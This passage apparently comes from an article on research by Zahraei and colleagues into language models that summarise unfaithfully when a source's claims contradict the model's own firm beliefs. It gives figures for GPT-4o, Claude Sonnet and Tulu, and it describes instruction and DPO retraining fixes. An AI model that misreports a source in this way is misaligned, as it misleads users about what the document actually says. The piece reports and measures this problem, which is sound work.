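The danger is probably small for most papers. The gap was close to zero on contested questions, including open scientific ones such as the nature of dark matter, because the models had no firm belief about them. The papers most at risk are those that contradict a model's firm beliefs, including both discredited work and real discoveries that overturn the accepted view.

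Telling the models to report only what the document states raised GPT-4o's faithfulness on disagreeable claims from 79% to 96%, but Claude Sonnet's only from 67% to 76%. The instruction made five of the fifteen models tested less faithful. Without it, one of the five, Gemma 3 12B, had often reported the claim accurately and added a separate warning, which the instruction forbade.

Zahraei and colleagues suspect that models learn from the preference data to avoid repeating harmful claims, even in a summary. When they removed safety examples from both stages of training, the gap on safety-related topics fell from 40 to 33 points, so those examples explain only part of the gap. The researchers also can't tell whether DPO itself or the preference pairs used in training are at fault.

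The same method can reduce the problem when the pairs are different. When the researchers repeated the DPO stage for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model using 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of a disagreeable source, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not test whether the retrained model had become less safe in other ways.
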